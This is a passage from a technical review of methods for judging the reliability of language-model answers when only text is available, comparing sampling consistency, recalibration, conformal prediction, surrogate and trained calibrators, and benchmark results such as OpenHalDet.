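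A developer could use LUQ to decide which biographies to withhold. Withholding the 15% of GPT-3.5's biographies with the highest uncertainty raised the average share of true claims from 68% to 75%. But LUQ's published score is for the whole question, so it doesn't show which sentence is wrong. LUQ-Atomic calculates support for individual facts as an intermediate step, and a program could display those values, but the reported correlations don't measure how well they would find errors.

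Agreement can also be misleading when a question has many good answers. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) make this objection to consistency checks in general in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. One biography of Marsh might cover her family and another her fieldwork. Every statement could be true, yet neither text would support much of the other.

### The false date under each method

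For the passage about Marsh, suppose that 8 of 20 new samples date the study to 1958, 9 give another year and 3 don't mention it. The table shows what each method would return and how much work it would take.

| Method | Result | Calls to the model being judged | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | Uncertainty of 0.50 for the claim about 1958 | 1 | One request to split the claims, about 135 short comparisons |
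| Entropy-production detector | A risk for every token, probably raised at "1958" | 1 | None after training |
| SelfCheckGPT, asking a model | Inconsistency of 0.60 for the last sentence | 21 | 60 requests to the judging model |
| LUQ | One uncertainty score for the question | 21 | About 1,260 comparisons |

The 135 comparisons for CCP come from 15 content words with nine alternatives each. The figure for LUQ assumes that every biography has three sentences.

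CCP gives the editor the most specific result. SelfCheckGPT identifies the right sentence but not the date, and it can give a true sentence a poor score if the sentence contains several facts. If five of the samples leave out the University of Glasgow, the judging model may label the second sentence as unsupported by those samples. The sentence would then score 0.25 even though all of it is true.

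All four methods would probably miss the error if the model had learned the wrong date. For example, if it gave "1958" a probability of 0.97, CCP's uncertainty would be 0.03, and there would be more than a 50% chance that all 20 samples gave that date.

Methods that use log-probabilities can also miss a date that follows from earlier text. Suppose the biography had said that Marsh was 37 when the study appeared. Since she was born in 1921, "1958" would be almost certain, and the uncertainty would show up at "37" instead. The same thing happens when a model chooses the date while reasoning before it writes the biography. New samples start again from the question, so they can still produce different years.

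CCP also has difficulty with words that span more than one token, such as a year split into "19" and "58". Fadeeva and colleagues used beam search to complete the alternative words. An ordinary API response lists alternatives only to the tokens the model wrote. It might show "63" as an alternative to "58", but not how the model would have continued after a different first token. This causes little trouble for years in the same century, which share a first token, but names can differ from the first token on.

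SelfCheckGPT and LUQ depend on the samples mentioning the study. If only 2 of the 20 do, there is almost nothing to compare, and the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a model would score the sentence as suspicious whether the date was right or wrong. A developer who sees only text can avoid this by turning the claim into a direct question, such as "In what year did Elena Marsh publish her study of alpine mosses?", and sampling short answers. Each answer then has to give a date, but every claim needs its own set of samples.

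## Labelled data and second models as substitutes

A developer who sees only a model's text can use past answers labelled right or wrong, or a second model, to judge how reliable its answers are. With labelled answers, the developer can convert a raw score into a realistic probability or train a separate model to predict which answers are wrong.

### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration fits a curve from raw score to observed accuracy. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

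probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

Logistic regression finds the a and b that best fit the labelled answers. If a = 5 and b = −4, stated confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 become 0.68, 0.50 and 0.27. The curve always rises when a is positive, so the answers keep the same order and ties, and AUROC stays the same.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose a model states 95%, 90% and 80% confidence on 100 answers each, and 70, 75 and 50 of them are right. The 95% answers were right less often than the 90% answers, so the method merges the two groups at 72.5%. This raises AUROC from 0.598 to 0.610, because pairs of right and wrong answers across the two groups, which were mostly in the wrong order, now count as ties. If the raw scores were already well ordered, merging them would usually lower AUROC slightly.

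Hayes and colleagues tested both methods on stated confidence. They used 1,953 answers to hard questions and fitted the curves on half of them.

| Stated confidence | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |

Most of the AUROC gain from isotonic regression came from one model, Qwen3.5, which must sometimes have been less accurate when it stated higher confidence. Calibration error almost disappeared, but the scores were still nearly useless. About 53% of the answers were right, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.53 would have produced a Brier score of 0.25, only slightly worse than the scores' 0.23.

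### Conformal prediction from text alone

Conformal prediction uses labelled answers to build a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, at least 80% of the sets should contain the right answer. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, adapted the method to models that return only text:

1. The program samples answers to each labelled question, for example 30 times.
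2. It gives each distinct answer a score, which is higher for less plausible answers.
3. It takes the scores of the right answers and finds the threshold that the required share of them, such as 80%, do not exceed.
4. For a new question, it keeps every sampled answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

The score is

score = −F + λ₁ × H − λ₂ × S

where F is the share of samples that give the answer, H is the entropy of all the answers to the question, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and S is the answer's similarity to the most common one. A second labelled set determines the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

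F alone would produce many ties. If ten samples split 6–4 on one question and 6–1–1–1–1 on another, the top answer to each has a share of 0.6, but H is 0.29 for the first and 0.53 for the second. S separates equally common answers to the same question.

Counting samples is a poor way to estimate the probabilities themselves. Su and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence would take 9,604 samples. Conformal prediction requires only a useful ordering, which takes far fewer samples.

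The guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't mean each set has an 80% chance of containing the right answer. The method also can't supply answers the model never gives. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled questions and tolerates 20% error, which makes the threshold the 80th lowest score. If the right answer never appears among the samples for 25 questions, the method gives those questions an infinite score. Only 74 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite, and even keeping every sampled answer would miss the 80% target.

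This may be why Su and colleagues tested such high error rates, from 20% to 45% on trivia and from 35% to 50% on search questions. At a 20% error rate on trivia, the sets for Llama-2-13B contained the right answer 80.1% of the time and averaged 2.19 answers. At 35% on search questions, they averaged 5.33 answers, which is too many for most users. A developer could still use set size as a warning and send any question with more than one candidate answer to a person.

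The guarantee also assumes that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition is weaker than requiring independent draws from the same distribution, but Schmaltz (2025) notes in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* that real applications often violate it in ways that are hard to foresee.

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that conformal prediction's guarantee may fail if new questions are reworded and the labelled ones are not, even if the meanings stay the same. Rewording both in the same way restores the guarantee. The main version of their method, which combines predictions over several paraphrases, needs the model's internal activations, so it doesn't work through a text-only API.

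### Borrowing another model's probabilities

A surrogate model is a second model whose probabilities stand in for the ones the target model doesn't return. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tried this in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, when neither GPT-4 nor Claude returned probabilities. They had GPT-4 and the open-weight model Llama 2 answer the same multiple-choice question separately, then used Llama 2's probability for its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer.

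The table shows GPT-4's results on 12 datasets. Each figure is accuracy in percent, averaged over every possible share of answers withheld, as in the comparison by Lin and colleagues.

| Source of confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.5 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1 |
| Agreement-based method with five GPT-4 samples | 82.8 |
| Stated confidence and Llama 2's probability | 83.4 |
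| Both of these plus the agreement-based method | 84.6 |

The surrogate worked because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Even a smaller Llama 2 model, which got only 47% of the questions right, gave results comparable to or better than those from stated confidence.

Combining the two signals helped because GPT-4's stated confidence was 0.9 on half of the questions. A weight of only 0.001 on the surrogate, Llama 2, was enough to break these ties. If GPT-4's stated confidence is 0.9 for two answers and Llama 2's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the combined scores are 0.8999 and 0.8995.

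However, this kind of surrogate measures how hard the question is, regardless of the target's answer. If GPT-4 chooses A and Llama 2 chooses B with a probability of 0.95, the method gives A a confidence of 0.95, even though Llama 2 chose B. The method may also work less well when the target is much stronger than the surrogate, because many questions that are hard for the surrogate will be easy for the target.

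A newer method computes a score for the target's actual answer. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, first train a small proxy model to imitate the target:

1. The target answers each of about 100 prompts 15 times, once at a temperature near 0 and 14 times at higher temperatures.
2. The program keeps the low-temperature answer and the nine others most similar to it, which gives about 1,000 examples.
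3. The proxy, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, learns to predict the text of these answers. A second network learns to distinguish the proxy's answers from the target's, and the proxy also trains to make that harder.

The program then runs the target's answer through the proxy and takes the raw scores (logits) for the most likely tokens at each position. It computes one uncertainty measure that rises when the scores are evenly spread and another that rises when they are low overall. It multiplies the two and averages the result over the least reliable fifth of the tokens.

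With GPT-4 as the target, AUROC was 0.808 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, compared with 0.661 for the best sampling methods in the comparison. It was 0.699 compared with 0.658 on biomedical questions, and 0.689 compared with 0.576 on trivia.

Imitation explains little of this result. On TruthfulQA, the same small model had an AUROC of 0.778 before any training on GPT-4's answers. Training added 0.02 to 0.03 for each of the three targets, which is about the size of the paper's error margins for the trained proxy. Half of the training prompts came from the dataset used for the test, so the gain could be smaller on a new task. A developer could reasonably try a small model without this training first.

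### Training a model to predict correctness

A trained calibrator learns from labelled answers to predict whether a new answer is correct. Unlike recalibration, it takes the text itself as input, so it can change how answers are ranked.

APRICOT, from *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (2024), trains a small model on questions and one target model's answers to them. The simple version learns to predict whether each answer is right. Another version groups similar questions and learns to predict the target model's accuracy on each group. If the target model got 12 of 20 similar questions right, the small model is trained to predict 0.6 for all 20. In four tests, the grouped version had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.83, and the simple version had 0.65 to 0.82.

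Grouping needs plenty of data and a good measure of similarity between questions. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), which also covers APRICOT, warns that the calibrator may fail on questions unlike its training data. A calibrator is also hard to train for summaries, translations or open-ended writing, which have no clear standard of correctness.

Pinocchio, from Hayes and colleagues, extends this approach to several target models at once. They fine-tuned an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 32,419 responses from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 9 text-only and 11 with images, mostly chosen because strong models score between 20% and 80% on them.

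Pinocchio takes as input the question, the answer and optional tags naming the benchmark and the target model. It outputs a single token meaning "correct" or "incorrect", and the score is the probability of "correct". This is like P(True), except that the probability comes from a second model trained for the task.

On the 1,953 test answers, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for raw stated confidence. These answers seem to come only from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, but a separate test on the four stronger training models gave a similar AUROC of 0.856. On thirteen models not used in its training, Pinocchio averaged 0.814, with 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra.

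The weaker models in the training data were important for this transfer. Calibrators trained only on the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814.

On new models, Pinocchio's probabilities are less reliable than its rankings. The table shows its calibration error on four unseen open-weight models, before and after recalibration with 100 labelled answers.

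| Target model | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| All four pooled | 0.810 | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |

A developer who wants to use Pinocchio's scores as probabilities should therefore first label about 100 answers from the intended task. When the researchers left a whole subject area out of the training data, 100 labels again reduced calibration error, from 0.271 to 0.050, but could not restore the lost ranking ability.

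### How much of Pinocchio's lead is real

The main comparison in the paper by Hayes and colleagues makes sampling methods look worse than they are. They computed semantic entropy from five answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, a small stand-in model, instead of from the target model's answers. The resulting AUROC of 0.467 does not measure how well the target's own samples would have worked.

An appendix has a fairer test, with ten samples per question drawn directly from Llama-3.1-8B and 100 questions from each of seven hard benchmarks. In the table, the middle column gives the reported AUROC for all 700 questions together, and the last column gives the average of the seven benchmark AUROCs listed in the paper.

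| Score | All questions together | Average within benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.476 | 0.474 |
| SPUQ (reworded questions) | 0.482 | 0.611 |
| Best graph-based score | 0.553 | 0.576 |
| Su and colleagues' conformal score | 0.574 | 0.632 |
| Pinocchio | 0.811 | 0.745 |

Semantic entropy stayed near chance even with 40 samples. The same program had an AUROC of 0.740 on TriviaQA, so the hard questions caused the poor result. Llama often repeated the same wrong reasoning in every sample, and the language-inference model, trained on short sentences, could not group answers several paragraphs long.

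Pinocchio's lead is smaller within benchmarks because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Llama got 53% of the questions right on one and 2% on another. If every answer received its benchmark's accuracy as a score, AUROC over all 700 questions would be 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's. That score would not separate right answers from wrong ones within any one benchmark, and most applications have questions of one kind.

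The same problem affects the headline result. On the main test set, scoring each answer only by its benchmark's accuracy would give an AUROC of about 0.75, higher than any of the baselines. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.863 overall but averaged 0.793 within benchmarks, with much weaker results on some, including 0.653 on graduate-level science questions and 0.671 on chemistry. Refusals and empty replies, which are easy to detect, also counted as wrong answers.

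Removing the benchmark and model tags lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813, while removing only the model tag lowered it to 0.850. The 0.813 figure is more relevant to a company, whose own questions don't come from a named benchmark. Even that figure may be somewhat inflated, because the style of a question can indicate which benchmark it came from.

Pinocchio does more than estimate question difficulty. Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some of the seven training models got right and others got wrong. When comparing answers to the same question, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.726, whereas a score based on the question alone would have 0.5. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed its overall AUROC by less than 0.02, so it doesn't depend much on hedging words.

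The main comparison has no log-probability baseline. An appendix tests four log-probability scores on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to hard questions, and all perform poorly, with AUROC from 0.413 for the average log-probability to 0.521 for the sum. The test mixes benchmarks of different difficulty and uses one small model that got about a fifth of the questions right, so it doesn't show that log-probabilities from a stronger model would be equally uninformative on short factual answers.

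The result on selective answering may be the most practical one for a company that already uses a text-only API. With a threshold that kept accuracy at 90%, Pinocchio accepted 27% to 35% of answers, depending on the target model. The stated-confidence and length baselines accepted far fewer at that accuracy. But 48 wrong answers, 2.5% of the test set, scored above 0.9. They were most common in questions about images, where a fluent answer can describe something that isn't there.

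### Checks by a different model

Without labels, a developer can ask a second model to judge the answer or to answer the same question. Asking directly for a judgement worked badly on Pinocchio's test set. GPT-5-mini estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer, and had an AUROC of 0.532. TypeSafe's commercial decision model, Jev, did better on the text questions, with an AUROC of 0.666, but Pinocchio had 0.868 on the same answers.

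Comparing answers from different models can reveal errors that one model repeats in every sample. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that disagreement between models was higher for wrong answers precisely when the model's own samples agreed. They measure the gap between two kinds of similarity:

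cross-model term = similarity among the model's own answers − similarity to other models' answers

They add this to a measure of the model's disagreement with itself. Suppose a model answers "hydrogen gas" in every sample, as in the hydrochloric acid example from Simhi and colleagues, so the similarity among its own answers is 1. If the other models mostly answer "hydrogen chloride" and their answers have an average similarity of 0.2 to "hydrogen gas", the cross-model term is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which reveals the error. If the question asks for an obscure person's birthday, these similarities might be 0.30 and 0.25. The cross-model term is then only 0.05, but the model's disagreement with itself already signals that the answer may be wrong.

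Hamidieh and colleagues tested the combined score with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. The score worked better than self-agreement alone, both for ranking answers and for deciding which ones to withhold. The models' similar size probably affected these results.

A much weaker checker disagrees with many correct answers. Suppose the target gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the checker flags every answer it disagrees with. If the checker repeats 30 of the target's 100 errors, it catches the other 70. A strong checker that agrees with 850 of the correct answers would flag 120 answers in total, 58% of them wrong. A weak checker that agrees with only 600 would flag 370, 19% of them wrong, because it raises six times as many false alarms.

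One crude score in Hayes and colleagues' stand-in test was the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's five answers that exactly matched the target's answer. Its AUROC was 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The checker was small, and two long answers rarely match word for word even when they reach the same conclusion. A developer should therefore compare only the final answers, or use a language model to judge whether the answers mean the same thing.

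Models trained on similar text may also share misconceptions, such as the one about the Great Wall, and their agreement then raises confidence in a false claim. Using models from different developers may reduce this risk, but their training text can still overlap.

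## How much accuracy is lost without log-probabilities

Researchers have mostly tested the substitutes for log-probabilities in separate experiments, with different models, questions and ways of marking answers, so an AUROC of 0.78 in one experiment and 0.72 in another doesn't show which method is better. To measure how much accuracy is lost without log-probabilities, researchers have to test methods that use them and methods that don't on the same models' answers to the same questions.

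In the broadest comparison, using the model's stated confidence instead of its log-probabilities lowered AUROC by about 0.07. Comparing only the text of five sampled answers lowered it by about 0.03. The loss depends heavily on the task, and text-only methods often do better than log-probabilities on summaries and other long answers.

### One answer or several

The comparison comes from the OpenHalDet benchmark. Li and colleagues tested two Llama models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They stored one main answer and five samples for each question, and every detector used the same text. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers left out the abstentions.

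The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models, with equal weight for each of the 17 datasets.

| | With log-probabilities | From text alone |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | P(True) 0.698; perplexity 0.682 | Stated confidence 0.608 |
| Five sampled answers | Entropy over wordings 0.665; SAR (sentence comparison only) 0.656 | SelfCheckGPT with language inference 0.655; SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore 0.652; word overlap 0.645 |

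Without log-probabilities, a user who wants a score from a single answer loses the most accuracy. Stated confidence scores 0.074 below perplexity and 0.090 below P(True). The model judges its own answer in both P(True) and stated confidence, so much of the 0.090 gap probably comes from using a token probability instead of a number the model writes.

With five samples, the best log-probability score is only 0.010 higher than the best text-only score, and a different choice of method could easily reverse that order. The table omits semantic entropy with log-probabilities because two of its results are unavailable. On the other datasets it averaged about 0.60, below all three text-only sampling scores.

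Five samples without log-probabilities also did slightly worse than one answer with them. In this test, the main benefit of log-probabilities was getting a usable score from a single answer. The benefit varied between models. SelfCheckGPT with language inference beat perplexity by 0.015 on Llama-3.2-3B but trailed it by 0.063 on Qwen3-14B.

Two oddities in the published results suggest caution about small differences. For Qwen3-8B, the figures for perplexity and entropy over wordings are identical to two decimal places of a percentage on four of the eight task types, which looks like a copying error. Also, none of the more than 500 AUROC values in the main table is below 0.5, although dozens are only just above it. Detectors no better than chance should score below 0.5 about as often as above it.

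One possible explanation is that the researchers chose the direction of each score to fit the labels, which would turn a result of 0.46 into 0.54. A user without labels couldn't do this. Many of the results for stated confidence are near 0.5, so its true loss of accuracy may be larger than the table shows.

### Short and long answers

Answer length explains much of the variation. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared methods on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one set of news summaries. They used the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, with up to 2,000 questions for most datasets.

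The metric was the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 when answers are withheld at random and 1 when they are withheld perfectly. AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another, rated the answers. The table pools all seven datasets and both models, and each row covers about the same number of answers.

| Answer length in characters | Likelihood of one answer | SAR, several answers with log-probabilities | Degree, several answers from text alone | Degree minus likelihood |
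|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.07 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.07 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.71 | +0.14 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.77 | +0.23 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.63 | +0.37 |

Likelihood does better than the degree-based score only on answers of up to six characters, such as a letter, a number or a short name. The degree-based score adds up each answer's similarity to the other sampled answers, and it does better on longer answers, where variation in wording makes likelihood less informative. SAR uses both several samples and log-probabilities, but it is never more than 0.03 ahead of the degree-based score, and it is 0.11 behind on the longest answers.

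The advantage on long answers is probably smaller within a single task. A row can contain both translations and summaries, and AlignScore may rate one much higher than the other. A score could then get a good ratio just by separating translations from summaries, as Pinocchio gained from differences between benchmarks. The separate results for summaries still point the same way as the table. Comparing samples worked best, and most scores based on the token probabilities of one answer had ratios near or below zero.

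The study has no figure for stated confidence on these two base models. Vashurin and colleagues tested stated confidence only on instruction-tuned models, which they treated as if log-probabilities were unavailable.

### Results by task

A developer usually has one task and can choose the method that suits it. The next table shows the best score with and without log-probabilities for each type of task in OpenHalDet, again averaged over the four models. Picking the best method after seeing the results inflates both scores, and inflates the log-probability score slightly more because it is the best of five methods rather than four.

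| Task | Best with log-probabilities | Best from text alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, eight datasets | 0.727 (P(True)) | 0.672 (SelfCheckGPT, inference) | −0.055 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.689 (perplexity) | 0.674 (SelfCheckGPT, inference) | −0.015 |
| News summaries | 0.612 (P(True)) | 0.631 (SelfCheckGPT, inference) | +0.019 |
| School maths | 0.787 (P(True)) | 0.740 (word overlap) | −0.047 |
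| Questions applying theorems | 0.707 (entropy over wordings) | 0.679 (SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore) | −0.028 |
| Program code | 0.680 (P(True)) | 0.641 (word overlap) | −0.039 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.769 (perplexity) | 0.716 (SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore) | −0.053 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.705 (perplexity) | 0.685 (SelfCheckGPT, inference) | −0.020 |

The loss stays within 0.055 only if the developer picks the right text-only method. On the theorem questions, the language-inference version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.530, little better than guessing, while the BERTScore version scored 0.679. On summaries, the language-inference version scored 0.045 higher than the BERTScore version. Choosing the wrong version of SelfCheckGPT can therefore lower the score more than losing log-probabilities does.

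For short factual questions, the loss appears to range from nothing to about 0.05. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA and CoQA, scores that compare samples, including text-only ones, did as well as any. Agnimo and colleagues found a clearer advantage for log-probabilities on short questions written from Wikipedia pages, where the two families of methods that use them had the highest average AUROC. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results on SimpleQA fall in between, with answer likelihood scoring 0.050 higher than agreement among samples for GPT-4.1 and 0.025 higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

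Log-probabilities work well for multiple-choice questions because the probability of a single answer letter can take any value between 0 and 1, while repeated samples give only a few possible scores. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues found that likelihood was the best method for Stable LM and the second best for Mistral, while methods that compare samples did much worse.

On such questions, users who see only text can do better by asking the model to state its confidence than by comparing samples. With instruction-tuned versions of the same models and with GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence beat comparing samples on MMLU, although it did worse on TriviaQA and CoQA. On OpenHalDet's multilingual questions, however, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.547. The models' weaker grasp of some languages might explain the difference, but developers should test stated confidence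 before relying on it.

Results on reasoning tasks are less consistent. P(True) was by far the best score on OpenHalDet's school maths problems, with an AUROC 0.20 higher than that of stated confidence. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, P(True) was mostly no better than random, which they suggest may be because their models were too small. OpenHalDet's models were about the same size but newer and instruction-tuned, which more likely explains the difference. On GSM8K, Vashurin and colleagues found that likelihood did much worse than the best methods, and that comparing samples did about as well as scores from one answer's token probabilities.

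Text-only methods did better on summaries in both studies, but both used XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. The advantage may not extend to longer summaries or other kinds of document.

For answers based on retrieved documents, OpenHalDet shows a loss of only 0.015 without log-probabilities, but Agnimo and colleagues found that few methods worked reliably, with or without them. Their answers also came from RAGTruth, with labels from human annotators. Text-only scores based on contradictions between samples were useful for short answers and long factual answers, but weaker for answers based on retrieved documents and for questions about things that don't exist.

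On RAGTruth, self-assessment was informative for only one of the three models, Llama-2-13B. For that model, a text-only version of P(True) had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the version that uses probabilities. Both did worse than counting tokens.

Agnimo and colleagues also measured how well the ranking of their 46 scores carried over to a different dataset or model. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When they kept the model and changed the dataset, the average τ was between 0.09 and 0.13. At a τ of 0.1, two scores keep the same order only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they kept the dataset and changed the model, τ was between 0.30 and 0.71. Results from the same dataset with a different model are therefore a better guide to how the scores will rank than results from the same model on a different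 dataset.

### The strongest methods for text alone

Wang and Zhang's comparison of 24 text-only methods shows how well users can judge reliability without log-probabilities. It has no log-probability baseline, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost, but it covers stronger models than the other studies do, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini.

The researchers used the same four models and three sets of open questions as in the test of different ways to state confidence, and added 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Methods that needed repeated answers used five per question. GPT-5.1 marked the answers to the open questions. The table shows the average AUROC for the leading methods and some simpler ones. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that type of question.

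| Method | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| Full distribution over answers, requested five times | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Two candidates with probabilities, requested five times | 0.820 | 0.848 |
| DiNCo, simplified | 0.817 | – |
| Single number, requested five times | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference | 0.783 | – |
| Degree | 0.782 | – |
| Full distribution, requested once | 0.771 | 0.795 |
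| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| Single number, requested once | 0.722 | 0.758 |
| T3 | – | 0.858 |
| UF Calibration | – | 0.856 |

On open questions, the top four methods are too close to rank. All four combine repeated answers with stated confidence, and they score 0.034 to 0.044 higher than the best method that only compares answers. Repeatedly asking for a full distribution is the easiest to recommend because its average calibration error was 0.09, compared with 0.13 for DiNCo and 0.16 for SteerConf. It also did well on multiple choice, unlike SteerConf.

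How useful stated confidence is seems to depend on the model. For GPT-5-mini, asking once for a full distribution gave an average AUROC of 0.817 on the open questions, compared with 0.769 for SPUQ, the best method that only compared five answers. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, asking once gave 0.765, and SelfCheckGPT gave 0.801.

OpenHalDet measured a loss of 0.07 using small models and a simple statement of confidence. The loss may be smaller for a stronger model that gives a full distribution, especially if it is asked several times.

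Among the methods that only compare answers, those that use language inference scored slightly higher than those that compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. SelfCheckGPT, the degree-based score and two other language-inference methods averaged between 0.781 and 0.783, while two embedding methods averaged 0.765 and 0.771. Wang and Zhang point out that two answers can have similar embeddings but conflict on a date or a name, and such details often determine whether an answer is right.

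More elaborate methods did not reliably help. A method that compares the steps of several chains of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.698, worse than asking the model once for a number. Valid arguments for the same answer can take different steps, so this method counts harmless variation as uncertainty. Another method, in which the model writes and weighs arguments for and against its answer, scored 0.721. A third used ten simulated experts and scored 0.787, about the same as SelfCheckGPT with five samples.

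The two best methods on multiple choice both rely on knowing the options. T3 has the model explain why each option might be correct, then shows it all the explanations and asks for probabilities. UF Calibration combines the variation among sampled answers with a test of how firmly the model holds to an option. It replaces the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model still prefers the original content.

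T3 can reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 66% of the questions correctly with T3 and between 75% and 83% with the other methods. A developer could avoid this by using T3 only to score an answer the model has already given.

### How marking can change the winner

All these comparisons depend on labels of which answers are correct, and errors in the labels can favour one kind of method. Older studies often marked answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer. If the reference is "The bridge did not collapse in 1940" and the model writes "The bridge did collapse in 1940", the ROUGE-L score is 0.92 out of 1. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the score is only 0.29. A cut-off of 0.3 would therefore mark the false answer as correct and the true one as wrong.

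Vashurin and colleagues found signs of such an effect in summarization. One log-probability score, which compares a text's probability with and without the source document, far outperformed every other method when they measured quality with ROUGE-L, but not when they used AlignScore.

Newer graders can also be biased. On translations, text-only scores based on language inference clearly performed best when AlignScore rated the output. When COMET, a model trained to rate translations, was used instead, no method was clearly best, although simple log-probability scores performed best for Mistral. AlignScore and language-inference models both judge whether one text supports another, so they may make similar mistakes, which would make the text-only scores look better than they are. The large advantage for long answers in the length table also depends on AlignScore's ratings.

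The choice between two capable language models as judges seems to matter less. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced their Llama judge with a Qwen model, the Qwen judge marked fewer long answers as hallucinated, but the comparison between uncertainty scores barely changed.

Some questions also have more than one acceptable answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a person asking in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. If the benchmark lists only 2018, it marks an answer of 2017 wrong, however confident the model is. Disagreement among the model's samples would reflect the ambiguity of the question, so it should not count for or against any method.

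### Length as a hidden signal

Marking errors do the most damage when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score. Agnimo and colleagues cite work, including Santilli and colleagues (2025), showing that comparisons are sensitive to response length and to how researchers judge correctness. These two influences can combine.

Suppose a model gives 500 short answers and 500 long ones, and 70% of each group are right. The grader marks every short answer correctly but rejects half of the right long answers because of their extra words. It marks 350 short and 175 long answers as right, and 150 short and 325 long answers as wrong. A score that only measures how short an answer is would have an AUROC of 0.68 against these labels and 0.50 against accurate ones. Likelihood falls as answers get longer, so these labels would inflate its AUROC too, but not the AUROC of text-only scores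 that don't depend on length.

Length can also be a real warning sign, as it was in RAGTruth, and a developer who has only the text can use it. But it is of little help in choosing between two responses of similar length. When Agnimo and colleagues divided the responses into five groups by length, the average AUROC of the token count within groups was 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.75 for Llama-2-13B over all lengths. If a comparison leaves out the token count, readers can mistake a complicated measure of length for a measure of uncertainty.

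Leaving out plain likelihood biases comparisons toward text-only methods. Vashurin and colleagues note that many studies compare new sampling methods with entropy-based scores but omit likelihood, which is hard to beat on short answers. In their tests on answers of three to six characters, average token entropy had a ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.56 for the text-only degree score and 0.62 for likelihood. A study with entropy as its only baseline would find the text-only score ahead by 0.26, even though likelihood, the best simple use of log-probabilities, beats that score by 0.06.

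Vashurin and colleagues also object to tests that use one model to compute the probabilities of text written by another. The model computing the probabilities might have written something quite different, so its probabilities are weak evidence of how well the original model's own would have worked.

### Models that cannot be tested

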